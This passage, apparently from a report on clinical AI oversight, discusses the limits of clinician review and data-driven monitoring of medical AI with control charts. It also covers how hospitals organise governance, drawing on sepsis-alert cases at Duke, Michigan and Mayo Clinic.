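Several critics think the arrangement asks too much of clinicians. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Agreeing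 with the software is therefore easier for her, even when she is fairly sure it is wrong.

It can also be hard to know how far to trust a tool in thyroid ultrasound. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 per cent of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2 per cent afterwards. Five patients are too few for general conclusions, but an operator in this experiment could not have used the tool's average accuracy to decide whether to believe it.

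Price, who teaches at the University of Michigan, adds that suitable clinicians are often unavailable. AI could bring specialist care to places without specialists, but a tool that needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers is of little use in a clinic without one. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, in settings where medical expertise is limited. Once the systems were in use, experts would check random samples of their work.

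*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that human review often shrinks to cursory approval and works mainly as "symbolic reassurance". The experiments with planted errors make this plausible but do not prove it, because most of the doctors in them were not specifically told to look for faults and faced no consequences for missing one.

Despite the critics' objections, clinician backup can work for a short, staffed period if the task is narrow. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The doctors who supervised AMIE's chats in Boston had most of these. Many hospitals could provide such conditions for several weeks, though few could do so permanently.

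Imperfect review is also most useful in the early weeks, because a hospital new to the system does not yet know the local error rate, which could be much higher than in earlier tests. In the model, a reviewer who catches only 40 per cent of errors slightly increases harm when the system errs in 2 per cent of cases, but prevents almost a third of the harm when it errs in 10 per cent. Once the hospital has good evidence that the system errs rarely, it has less reason to keep her reviewing every case.

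A reviewer is more likely to succeed if her task is narrow. She can check a pharmacy record to see whether a patient takes a medicine that interacts with apixaban, whereas "make sure the AI is right" could mean almost anything. Price himself says that hospitals should define what they expect of a reviewer and help her do it. He is still right about clinics with no suitable reviewer, and a short period of backup there would need doctors from elsewhere. But his alternative also requires somebody to try the system on real patients first, and those patients need protection while the evidence comes in.

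### Ways to strengthen review

**Recording the clinician's view first.** *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) reports an experiment in which having physicians commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's output did not make them better at overseeing the system. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, and it might be expected to reduce automation bias. It may still help physicians keep their skills, though diagnosis takes longer.

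*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to store the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose a doctor changes her decision in 30 of 500 cases after seeing the AI's result, and a later check finds that 22 of the changes corrected an error and 8 introduced one. Those 8 cases reveal automation bias, but an agreement rate such as Utah's would count them as successes.

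**Warnings about particular outputs.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with almost the same design as the Pakistani one but a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians could consult the model's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

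This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, though it comes from written cases. If the three models miss the same serious error as the system they are rating, the light beside it will be green, and the doctor may trust the wrong output more than she would have without the light. Even simple general warnings may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that they reduced how much people absorbed an AI's bias, but the participants were not clinicians.

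Natural errors are too rare to give a quick estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, so a hospital can plant known errors among her cases. With an error rate of 2 per cent, 250 cases contain about 5 natural errors. If she catches 4 of the 5, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent, and the hospital would have to find the one she missed before it could calculate that range. If it plants 40 errors and she catches 28, the range narrows to about 55 to 82 per cent.

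Planting errors works best when reviewers check the system's output before it is issued, because the software can then withdraw a planted error before it affects anyone. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests but not which ones. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, since a tenfold overdose is easier to spot than an out-of-date diagnosis. The hospital should also count how often reviewers wrongly override the system during the tests, in case the tests make them too suspicious.

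Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. Researchers have used the method repeatedly in experiments, but there is little evidence on how it works in a live clinical service.

**Limits on volume.** A doctor who approves 200 renewals in a four-hour session has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the record. A hospital can cap the number of cases per session and investigate approvals that took less time than reading the record would. In the mammogram study, reading times and sensitivity fell together, but the study cannot show that slower reading would have restored the lost sensitivity. No safe number of cases per hour seems to have been established, so a hospital would have to find its own by checking whether clinicians miss more planted errors late in a session.

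As with the retinal photographs in Thailand, the benefit of a second reader depends on the rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose the system again errs in 2 per cent of cases, and each of the two doctors independently catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct outputs.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Patients with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
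| One doctor decides | 60% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Either of two doctors can override | 84% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Both doctors must agree to override | 36% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| A third doctor settles disagreements | 65% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Letting either doctor override the system catches the most errors, but it also doubles the number of wrong overrides, so more patients end up with an error than if there were no review. That rule makes sense only when a missed error does much more harm than a wrong override. A third opinion gives the best result here, and the third doctor would need to see only about 3 per cent of cases.

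Real doctors are less independent than the table assumes, so the gains would be smaller. They tend to miss the same errors if the second doctor can see the first one's decision, or if both rely on a summary written by the AI. The second doctor should therefore work from the original records and decide before learning what the first one thought.

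## What can data scientists see that clinicians cannot?

Each clinician sees only her own cases, so a data scientist who pools everyone's can notice sooner that a system is getting worse.

### Two hundred alerts instead of four

Suppose a hospital's sepsis software raises 200 alerts a week, of which 30 per cent are normally right. Then the laboratory changes how it reports a test, and only 15 per cent are right. A nurse who answers four alerts a week has little chance of noticing. All four would be false in about 24 per cent of weeks before the change and about 52 per cent of weeks after it, so a week of only false alarms could easily be bad luck.

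A data scientist can plot the weekly figure for the whole hospital on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark a measure's normal range. For a proportion, the usual limits are three standard errors either side of the normal value:

limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n],

where p is the normal proportion and n is the number of alerts in the week. Here the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the limits are about 20 and 40 per cent. If the true value has fallen to 15 per cent, the first week's figure will be below the lower limit about 98 times in 100. If nothing has changed, the chart will give a false alarm about once in seven years.

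If the nurse had only her own alerts to go on, a figure of 15 per cent would not reach the edge of the normal range until she had answered 84 of them, which would take 21 weeks. She would also have to find out what happened to each patient.

The chart works less well in a small hospital. With 20 alerts a week, the lower limit is below zero, so no weekly figure could fall below it, and the data scientist would have to pool several weeks. The formula also treats alerts as independent. If the software raises ten alerts about the same patient, they will probably all be right or all be wrong, and limits based on the raw count will be too narrow.

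### Slow declines

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) is the founding account of how hospitals could monitor AI with these charts. Factories developed the charts, and hospitals already used them for other purposes. The paper distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a system working as expected, from special-cause variation, which means that something has changed, such as the hospital's guidelines for treating low blood pressure. The limits on a chart help staff investigate special-cause variation without reacting to ordinary scatter.

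Weekly limits are poor at detecting small declines. If the positive predictive value in the example fell from 30 to 25 per cent, the chart would take about 17 weeks on average to signal it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small weekly shortfalls. The decline would reduce the number of correct alerts from about 60 in 200 to about 50. The data scientist takes the midpoint, 55, and adds each week's shortfall from it to a running total. Weeks above 55 lower the total, but never below zero. In this example, she investigates when the total passes 22.

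| Week | True alerts out of 200 | Shortfall from 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 49 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 56 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 47 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 48 | 7 | 23 |

None of these weeks would look abnormal on the ordinary chart, but the running total passes 22 in the fifth week, which is about the average delay for a decline of this size. But the data scientist has to choose in advance what size of decline to look for, and has to know the system's normal performance, which a hospital new to the system can only estimate.

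When accuracy falls, the team also needs to know why. The hospital may be treating different patients, or the same signs may now be linked to different outcomes. Feng, Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend charting the inputs separately from the relationship between inputs and outcomes. In a simulation of software that forecasts blood pressure, they changed both at the thirtieth patient, and their charts signalled at the thirty-fifth. Real changes are rarely so abrupt, and at the time of writing few studies had tried such methods on live medical data.

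Newer methods extend the idea to images, which contain too many values to chart one by one. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study, describes several, including CheXstray. CheXstray combines information about the scan, the software's predicted probabilities and a compressed numerical description of each image. It compares recent images with a reference set and produces a single measure of how far they have drifted. The team can detect drift without waiting for diagnoses, but it still has to find out whether the software misreads the unfamiliar images.

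### What teams monitor

Some measures are available as soon as the software runs, while others depend on knowing what happened to the patients.

| What the team tracks | A fault it can reveal | Does the team need patient outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | A laboratory feed has stopped | No |
| Alerts per 100 patients | The patients or the data have changed | No |
| Overrides and ignored alerts | Staff no longer find the alerts useful | No |
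| Software versions | An update has altered the outputs | No |
| Calibration | Predicted risks are now too high or too low | Yes |
| Results by patient group | The system fails for one group | Yes |

Missing inputs are especially hard to notice at the bedside. If a ward's temperature readings stop reaching a sepsis model that treats blanks as normal, patients' scores fall and nurses see fewer alerts, as they would on a quiet shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that even a routine update to the record system can change what a variable means. They want governance teams to check the model's inputs and outputs after such updates, and clinicians to report models that seem to behave differently.

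El Arab and colleagues cite a study that found that a model's calibration can worsen while it still ranks patients well. Suppose the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 60 expected cases of sepsis, but only 35 occur. A doctor could hardly notice that patients with a stated risk of 6 per cent now develop sepsis 3.5 per cent of the time, but a data scientist comparing the totals would see a gap of 25 cases, which is too large to put down to chance.

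An overall figure can also hide a failure in one group. If the software catches 72 of 90 septic patients on the general wards but only 4 of 10 on the dialysis unit, its overall sensitivity is 76 per cent, which might seem acceptable.

Override rates are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to collect. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a rule-based alert, not an AI system, that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one location. The technical group found no logic errors or software changes. Only interviews with staff revealed the several factors behind the rise. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13 per cent of sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes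 this to alert fatigue and workload as well as to the model.

Teams should also record which alerts staff saw, because many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts for a while. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this muting, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, and muting it also silenced the alerts nearer the time they became ill.

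The record of every output should include the software version. If the positive predictive value is 30 per cent under one version and 10 per cent under the next, the figure for a month split evenly between them will be 20 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends an audit trail and a plan for going back to the earlier version. It also recommends that departments set thresholds in advance, one for a warning and another for stopping the system.

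Some systems decline much faster than others. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis across several fields in which 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, though it cautions that the figure does not apply to pathology tools. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses across the country. A hospital with more varied patients or faster-changing practice might see more drift.

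### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and the hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. University researchers later found that the model's accuracy was poor.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first case.

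| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still normal, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise because the hospitals were emptying. A team that charted only the number of alerts would have missed this. At a hospital that normally has 1,000 patients and followed the average pattern, a control chart of the share would have crossed its upper limit two weeks after the first case, at least a week before Michigan's pause.

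Nurses at Michigan still raised the alarm, so clinicians can notice a system-wide problem if it is big enough to disrupt their work. But they could not tell from the bedside whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so more of them might have needed an alert. Another explanation, from Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, is that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they cannot confirm it.

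The pause was reasonable under either explanation. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis.

### What monitoring found at the Mayo Clinic

In a more recent example, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that a Mayo Clinic team built for the clinic's own radiologists. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process scans, and none makes a diagnosis by itself. The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, it often learned that results were missing from radiologists' complaints.

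The simplest measure, the number of times each algorithm ran in a week, showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One, which traces nerve pathways in brain scans, stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the images and the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran it by hand until the team had updated the routing rules. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, had lost access to its images after changes to the hospital's computer systems. The team retired it because a similar model was already in use.

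A control chart also showed an unexpected peak in how often users accepted or rejected the results of an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user had been responding to these results by mistake while looking for those of another algorithm. A result accepted by mistake can enter the patient's record. The team then revised its training material.

Software that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed to produce anything. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. In its 2024 annual review, the team pooled the reports and found that many involved images from new photon-counting CT scanners. The software worked well on some images from those scanners but failed on images with very large dimensions or very thin slices, which the scanners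 often produced.

The team stopped sending these large images to the software and began developing a model that could handle them. This also saved time, because the software had often run for over an hour on such images before failing. For much of 2024, the monthly failure rate had kept rising while the running average stayed below 5 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the average would have thought the problem was small.

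These findings are mostly technical faults, which a computer can count. When the software drew an outline in the wrong place, the team usually relied on a person to notice and report it. Cook and colleagues are also describing their own work and had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the monitoring improved patients' care.

### How treatment hides accuracy

Even a team with data on patient outcomes can misread them, because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The system flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80 per cent. Doctors treat those 80 and prevent deterioration in 40. The other 60 patients deteriorate, 40 with an alert and 20 without, so the measured sensitivity is 40 ÷ 60, or 67 per cent.

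| Flagged patients whom treatment saves | Deteriorate with an alert | Deteriorate without an alert | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 40 of 80 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 60 of 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 80 of 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Positive predictive value falls in the same way. If the system also flags 120 patients who were never going to deteriorate, 80 of its 200 alerts (40 per cent) are right. After treatment saves 40 of those 80 patients, only 20 per cent of the alerts appear right. A control chart would signal a serious failure just as the system began to save lives. Feng, Phillips and colleagues observe that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

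An alert can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the alert was active throughout the study and may have led doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Researchers often use those same orders to identify sepsis in the records, so an alert can prompt orders that are later counted as evidence that it was right.

Retraining the model on such records could do harm, because the model would learn that patients with certain warning signs tend to recover without learning that they recovered because doctors treated them. It might then stop flagging those patients. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study showing that teams could avoid harmful retraining if their monitoring accounted for this feedback.

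The most reliable correction is to hide the system's output for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy in them. In the example, though, a hospital that hid the alerts for 100 patients who were going to deteriorate would lose the chance to save 40 of them. Hiding alerts is much easier to justify while nobody knows whether they help. It is also slow, because a hospital that hides alerts for 5 per cent of patients needs 2,000 deteriorating patients to get 100 in the hidden group.

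**Weighting untreated patients.** A data scientist can instead use the patients whom doctors did not treat and give some of them more weight. If doctors treat nine out of ten high-risk patients, the one untreated patient counts as ten. The estimate depends on a few unusual people and on knowing how likely each patient was to be treated. That likelihood changes as doctors' trust in the system changes.

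**Comparing patients with the same predicted risk.** Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*, avoid the weights. They follow untreated patients only, and ask whether those with a given predicted risk deteriorate more or less often than before. The method is valid if either of two assumptions holds:

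- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would have fared without treatment.
- Doctors do use information missing from the records, but the bias this causes stays constant over time.

The second assumption is easier to meet. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, doctors treat those who look worst, and only 20 per cent of the rest deteriorate. That figure underestimates the risk for the whole group. But if it later rises to 30 per cent while doctors choose patients in the same way, the ten-point rise still reflects a real change.

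This method can work less well when doctors trust the model too much. In one of the team's simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent, which left very few untreated high-risk patients to follow. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to show it. A similar problem arises if doctors suspect that the model has gone wrong and start relying on their own observations. In the worst case simulated, the chance of detecting the fault dropped by 30 per cent.

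The team also tried the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signalled a shift in late 2020 and suggested that it had begun in May. The anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-sickness drugs, the pandemic had altered who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not separate these causes. A delay of several months is also long for a hospital in its first weeks with a system, though a busier service would collect cases faster.

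Even a correct accuracy figure does not show how many patients the system helps. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that accuracy evaluations without data on the effects of treatment need strong assumptions, give only a best-case limit or do not measure anything meaningful.

### Monitoring language models

The team can tell whether a sepsis alert was right once it knows whether the patient had sepsis, but a chatbot's reply to a patient with a headache has no single correct version. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad reply may differ from a good one only by omitting the advice to seek urgent care for a stiff neck and fever. Baydili and colleagues add that these models' outputs vary with the prompt and context and give little indication of how well calibrated they are.

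Teams can get round part of this problem by asking reviewers specific questions about a reply, such as whether it mentions the warning signs or names a medicine that the patient is allergic to. Clinicians have to write these questions, and they may still disagree about the answers, as the physicians who rated visits at Penda Health often did. Other measures need no clinical judgement, such as the length of replies, the time patients wait and the share of conversations that the system escalates. A data scientist can track these on ordinary control charts.

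Many services reach a language model over the internet, and the supplier may change the model while the product keeps its name. This makes updates harder to spot than with software that a hospital runs itself. A hospital can check for changes by sending the same 200 invented cases to the system each week. If 95 per cent of the replies normally pass the clinicians' checks, a result below about 90 per cent would call for an investigation. The hospital needs several weeks of results first, because replies can vary even when the model has not changed. The invented cases become less useful if patients start asking about something new.

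Clinicians cannot read thousands of replies a week, so a team may use another language model to grade them. *Anna* describes this approach in veterinary medicine, where GPT-4o checks a diagnostic classifier's predictions against the animals' final diagnoses. An expert reviews every case in which GPT-4o finds a mismatch. Staff also check some of its other results by hand, which is essential because GPT-4o could wrongly report a match.

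Grading free text is harder, and even a modest error rate in the grader can badly distort the measured harm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the grader flags 80 per cent of the harmful replies and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 16 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones, so the reported harm rate will be 6.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If the true rate then doubles to 4 per cent, the reported rate rises only to 8 per cent. That is within the normal range of a weekly control chart, so the team would probably not notice.

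The team can correct the figure if it knows how accurate the grader is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here the calculation gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2 per cent. If the grader actually flags 6 per cent of harmless replies rather than 5, the result is 0.7 per cent. Clinicians therefore have to measure the grader's accuracy carefully, and measure it again whenever the grader changes. Its supplier may change it without notice.

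Clinicians also need to read some replies that the grader passed. In the example, it passed 935 replies, of which 4 were harmful. A clinician who read 100 of the 935 at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of missing all 4. As with prescription renewals, clinicians can sample the riskiest conversations more heavily.

Live monitoring is already in use, but there is little evidence on how well it works. The language-model studies that El Arab and colleagues found in a search up to February 2026 tested systems before deployment and do not show whether it works. One study found an error that a grader could easily miss, in which a model reasoned correctly about a scan but then gave the wrong conclusion.

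### Late labels, small groups and clinical judgement

Most of these calculations need a label for each patient that records whether the patient had the condition or came to harm. For software that predicts death within 30 days, the label arrives a month after the prediction, and the system may have scored thousands more patients by then. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest also tracking how well the software predicts survival to five days, as an early warning. The 30-day results are still needed, because a model could predict five-day survival well but 30-day survival badly.

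Labels can also be wrong, or change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that when hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, they recorded more sepsis diagnoses. Under such a policy, a sepsis model's positive predictive value could rise even though the model had not improved.

Some systems remove the people who used to supply the labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that hospitals audit X-ray reports partly by looking for discrepancies between readers, which they cannot do once software reports normal films without a radiologist. It proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the films that the software has cleared. It argues that hospitals cannot rely on reports of harm, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

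Better software cannot make estimates for small groups precise. Suppose a hospital sees 12 septic patients from the dialysis unit in a year, and the system catches 9. The true sensitivity for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. Hospitals can pool their data to narrow the range, but a fault caused by one hospital's records may then be hard to see in the combined results. Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms. A team that charts 20 groups every week can expect about three false alarms a year with limits of three standard errors, or about 47 with limits of two, which would catch problems sooner.

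A data scientist also has neither the training nor the authority to decide which errors matter clinically. She may find that a system overstates the risk of sepsis by five percentage points in people who are nearly well. That error could be far outside the limits on her chart and still harm no one, if doctors would treat a patient the same way at a risk of 1 per cent as at 6. Conversely, a chatbot might tell one pregnant woman to keep taking a medicine that can injure the foetus. One such reply in 5,000 is an error rate of 0.02 per cent, which would not show up on any chart, but an obstetrician who read the reply would want the system stopped immediately.

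## Who in a hospital should watch, decide and switch a system off?

A data scientist may find a fault without knowing how dangerous it is for patients, and a clinician who sees the danger may not know how to stop the software. So before a hospital starts using a system, it has to settle who watches the system, who decides what to do about a fault and who can switch it off.

### Four ways to organise the work

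Two proposals from 2020 would give the job to specialists: algorithmic stewardship (Eaneff and colleagues) and a department of clinical AI (Cosgriff and colleagues). In *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (2022), Panch, Duralde and colleagues combine the two and call for a new medical specialty whose members have "ultimate accountability" for putting AI into use. Its department would evaluate, monitor and recalibrate each system, and train both clinicians and data scientists. In effect, clinicians with special training would have the final say, and data scientists would do much of the technical work. Panch and colleagues also want a separate body to oversee the department, much as ethics boards oversee research. Its approvals would cover a stated purpose and expire. They accept that none of this is feasible yet. In the more ambitious version in *Algor-ethics* (2024),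 the local departments would be branches of one global virtual institution.

Feng and colleagues would rather extend hospitals' existing quality-improvement teams. These teams usually belong to one department, but an AI team would have to span several because no single clinical department has all the necessary skills. A department of biostatistics or epidemiology could host it. Data scientists gain most under this plan because they choose the monitoring methods and help update the models. Clinicians and administrators explain how changes such as a new treatment guideline will affect a model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to suspend a model whose performance has dropped substantially, but they do not say who should make that decision.

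University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, appoints a team of clinicians, algorithm developers, data scientists and IT specialists for each algorithm, and they decide together whether and how to use it (Leiner, Bennink and colleagues, *Bringing AI to the clinic*, 2021). Lawyers, ethicists and patients can join. The algorithms run on a shared platform, so staff can withdraw a faulty one centrally and tell its users. The platform also keeps old versions, which makes it easier to restore one. The number of teams makes this approach difficult. Leiner and colleagues expect a typical hospital to need dozens of algorithms, and 40 algorithms with five people each would mean 200 places to fill.

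Some American health systems have instead appointed a chief health AI officer, a single executive responsible for all the AI tools in use. Staff then know whom to call, and the officer can overrule a department that wants to keep a failing tool. But one person cannot know every ward or check every model, so the officer still depends on clinicians and data scientists to report faults.

### How Duke introduced Sepsis Watch

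At Duke, Sepsis Watch alerts went to a rapid response nurse, who read the patient's chart before telephoning an emergency physician. The Sepsis Watch team chose this arrangement because an earlier alert system had worn out frontline staff without improving patients' outcomes. One nurse per 12-hour shift carried the Sepsis Watch tablet alongside her other duties. According to Sendak and colleagues, the team judged that one nurse should receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

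The nurses and emergency physicians had rarely worked together. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between them. Clinicians promoted the system to their colleagues while the statisticians stayed in the background, and nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians. The nurses thought the software was accurate. The physicians trusted it less and complained that the calls interrupted them, often without telling them anything new. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a Sepsis Watch call within the hour. Some nurses waited for more information before calling, and one said it would be hard to tell physicians she did not work with to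 start antibiotics. During the early calls, some physicians worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these problems were, and four of the participants had helped design the system. But the interviews do suggest a weakness in having a nurse pass warnings to a physician. The nurse can filter out some false alarms but cannot order treatment, so treatment can be delayed even when a warning is correct, if the nurse hesitates to call or the physician does not believe the nurse.

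Duke also set up a governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders, which approved every change to the system. One of its four goals was to promote the use of Sepsis Watch, which is awkward for a committee that might have to decide to stop it. Its weekly reports gave the number of patients flagged, how long they waited for review and how often they received the recommended tests and treatments, so the committee could see whether staff were acting on the alerts. None of the listed measures counted false alarms or missed patients, so the reports contained little about whether the alerts were right. A separate web page showed daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs.

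The work took about 8,000 staff hours, or more than four people working full time for a year, not counting students and trainees. An earlier, simpler prediction model at Duke had cost an estimated 220,000 dollars, and Sepsis Watch took significantly more resources. Some of that effort went into infrastructure that later projects could use. Duke launched five more machine learning projects in April 2019.

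The benefit to patients is much less clear. The US government measures how often hospitals complete a bundle of tests and treatments for sepsis within three and six hours. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary results that a Duke manager presented at a conference. Compliance with the bundle averaged 28 per cent from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and 63 per cent over the next two quarters. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, claims that compliance with the three-hour part doubled.

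These figures probably overstate the software's effect. If compliance was already rising before the launch, an average over nearly three years understates the starting point. Duke had another reason to improve, because the government was moving towards publishing hospitals' results. Sendak and colleagues give a baseline of 51 per cent for March to August 2018, before the launch that November. They counted emergency patients with sepsis who had received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, which is probably a less demanding measure than the one in the conference talk.

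The health technology association HIMSS credits Sepsis Watch with a 31 per cent fall in Duke's sepsis mortality rate. The claim appears on a page promoting HIMSS's own certification scheme, with no dates or study design. Duke registered a before-and-after study with compliance with the sepsis care bundle as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one, but the results do not appear to have been published in a journal.

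San Diego's COMPOSER has better evidence. Boussina and colleagues found that after its introduction, bundle compliance rose by 5 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. Their study was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the result. For Sepsis Watch, the strongest recent evidence concerns prediction only. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on records of 205,005 past emergency department encounters at another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites.

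### A fault, hour by hour

Suppose a hospital has one nurse taking its sepsis alerts, as Duke did. She normally receives four an hour and spends ten minutes on each. At six one morning, the laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, which makes every number nine times as high. The software is still set to the old units, so when a normal result of 1.5 arrives as 13.5, it interprets it as a sign of life-threatening illness.

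By seven o'clock, the nurse has received eight alerts, which take 80 minutes to check. She is two patients behind and will fall behind by two more every hour, and one of the patients waiting may really have sepsis. She notices that several flagged patients are sitting up and eating breakfast. She is the first to suspect a fault, but she cannot tell whether it is in the software or the laboratory.

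If the data scientist has set an automatic alarm on the inputs, she finds out at about the same time. With 20 lactate tests an hour, a jump in the median from 1.6 to 14 would be too large to mistake for chance. An alarm on the number of alerts would be slower. Even if alerts doubled, the three-hour total would exceed its upper control limit only about 60% of the time. A page of daily averages like Duke's might not show the change until the next morning.

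At half past seven, the nurse calls the system's clinical owner, an emergency physician responsible for how the hospital uses it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) recommends naming such an owner for every system. The physician hides the alerts from staff and asks the wards to go back to their older sepsis checklist.

She then has to protect the patients already affected. Twelve have set off alerts since six o'clock, and about half of them would have done so anyway, so staff cannot ignore all twelve. Doctors re-examine each patient and stop any fluids or antibiotics started only because of the alert. The laboratory also has to warn every ward about the new units, because a doctor who glances at the number could misread it as the software did.

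Meanwhile, the data scientist looks for the cause. Feng and colleagues suggest using a fishbone diagram, whose branches show possible causes of a fault, such as a change in the patients, the inputs or the disease. The software version and the number of patients are the same as yesterday. Only the lactate values changed at six, and the laboratory confirms the reason. By ten, an engineer has added a conversion to the data feed.

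The data scientist reruns the morning's records through the repaired system, and the twelve alerts fall to six. She then runs it on live data for four hours without showing staff the output. She expects about 16 alerts, but anything from 8 to 24 would be normal. The test can catch a large fault but not a small loss of accuracy, so the physician also reads the charts of the patients flagged. They both approve the system's return to use at two in the afternoon.

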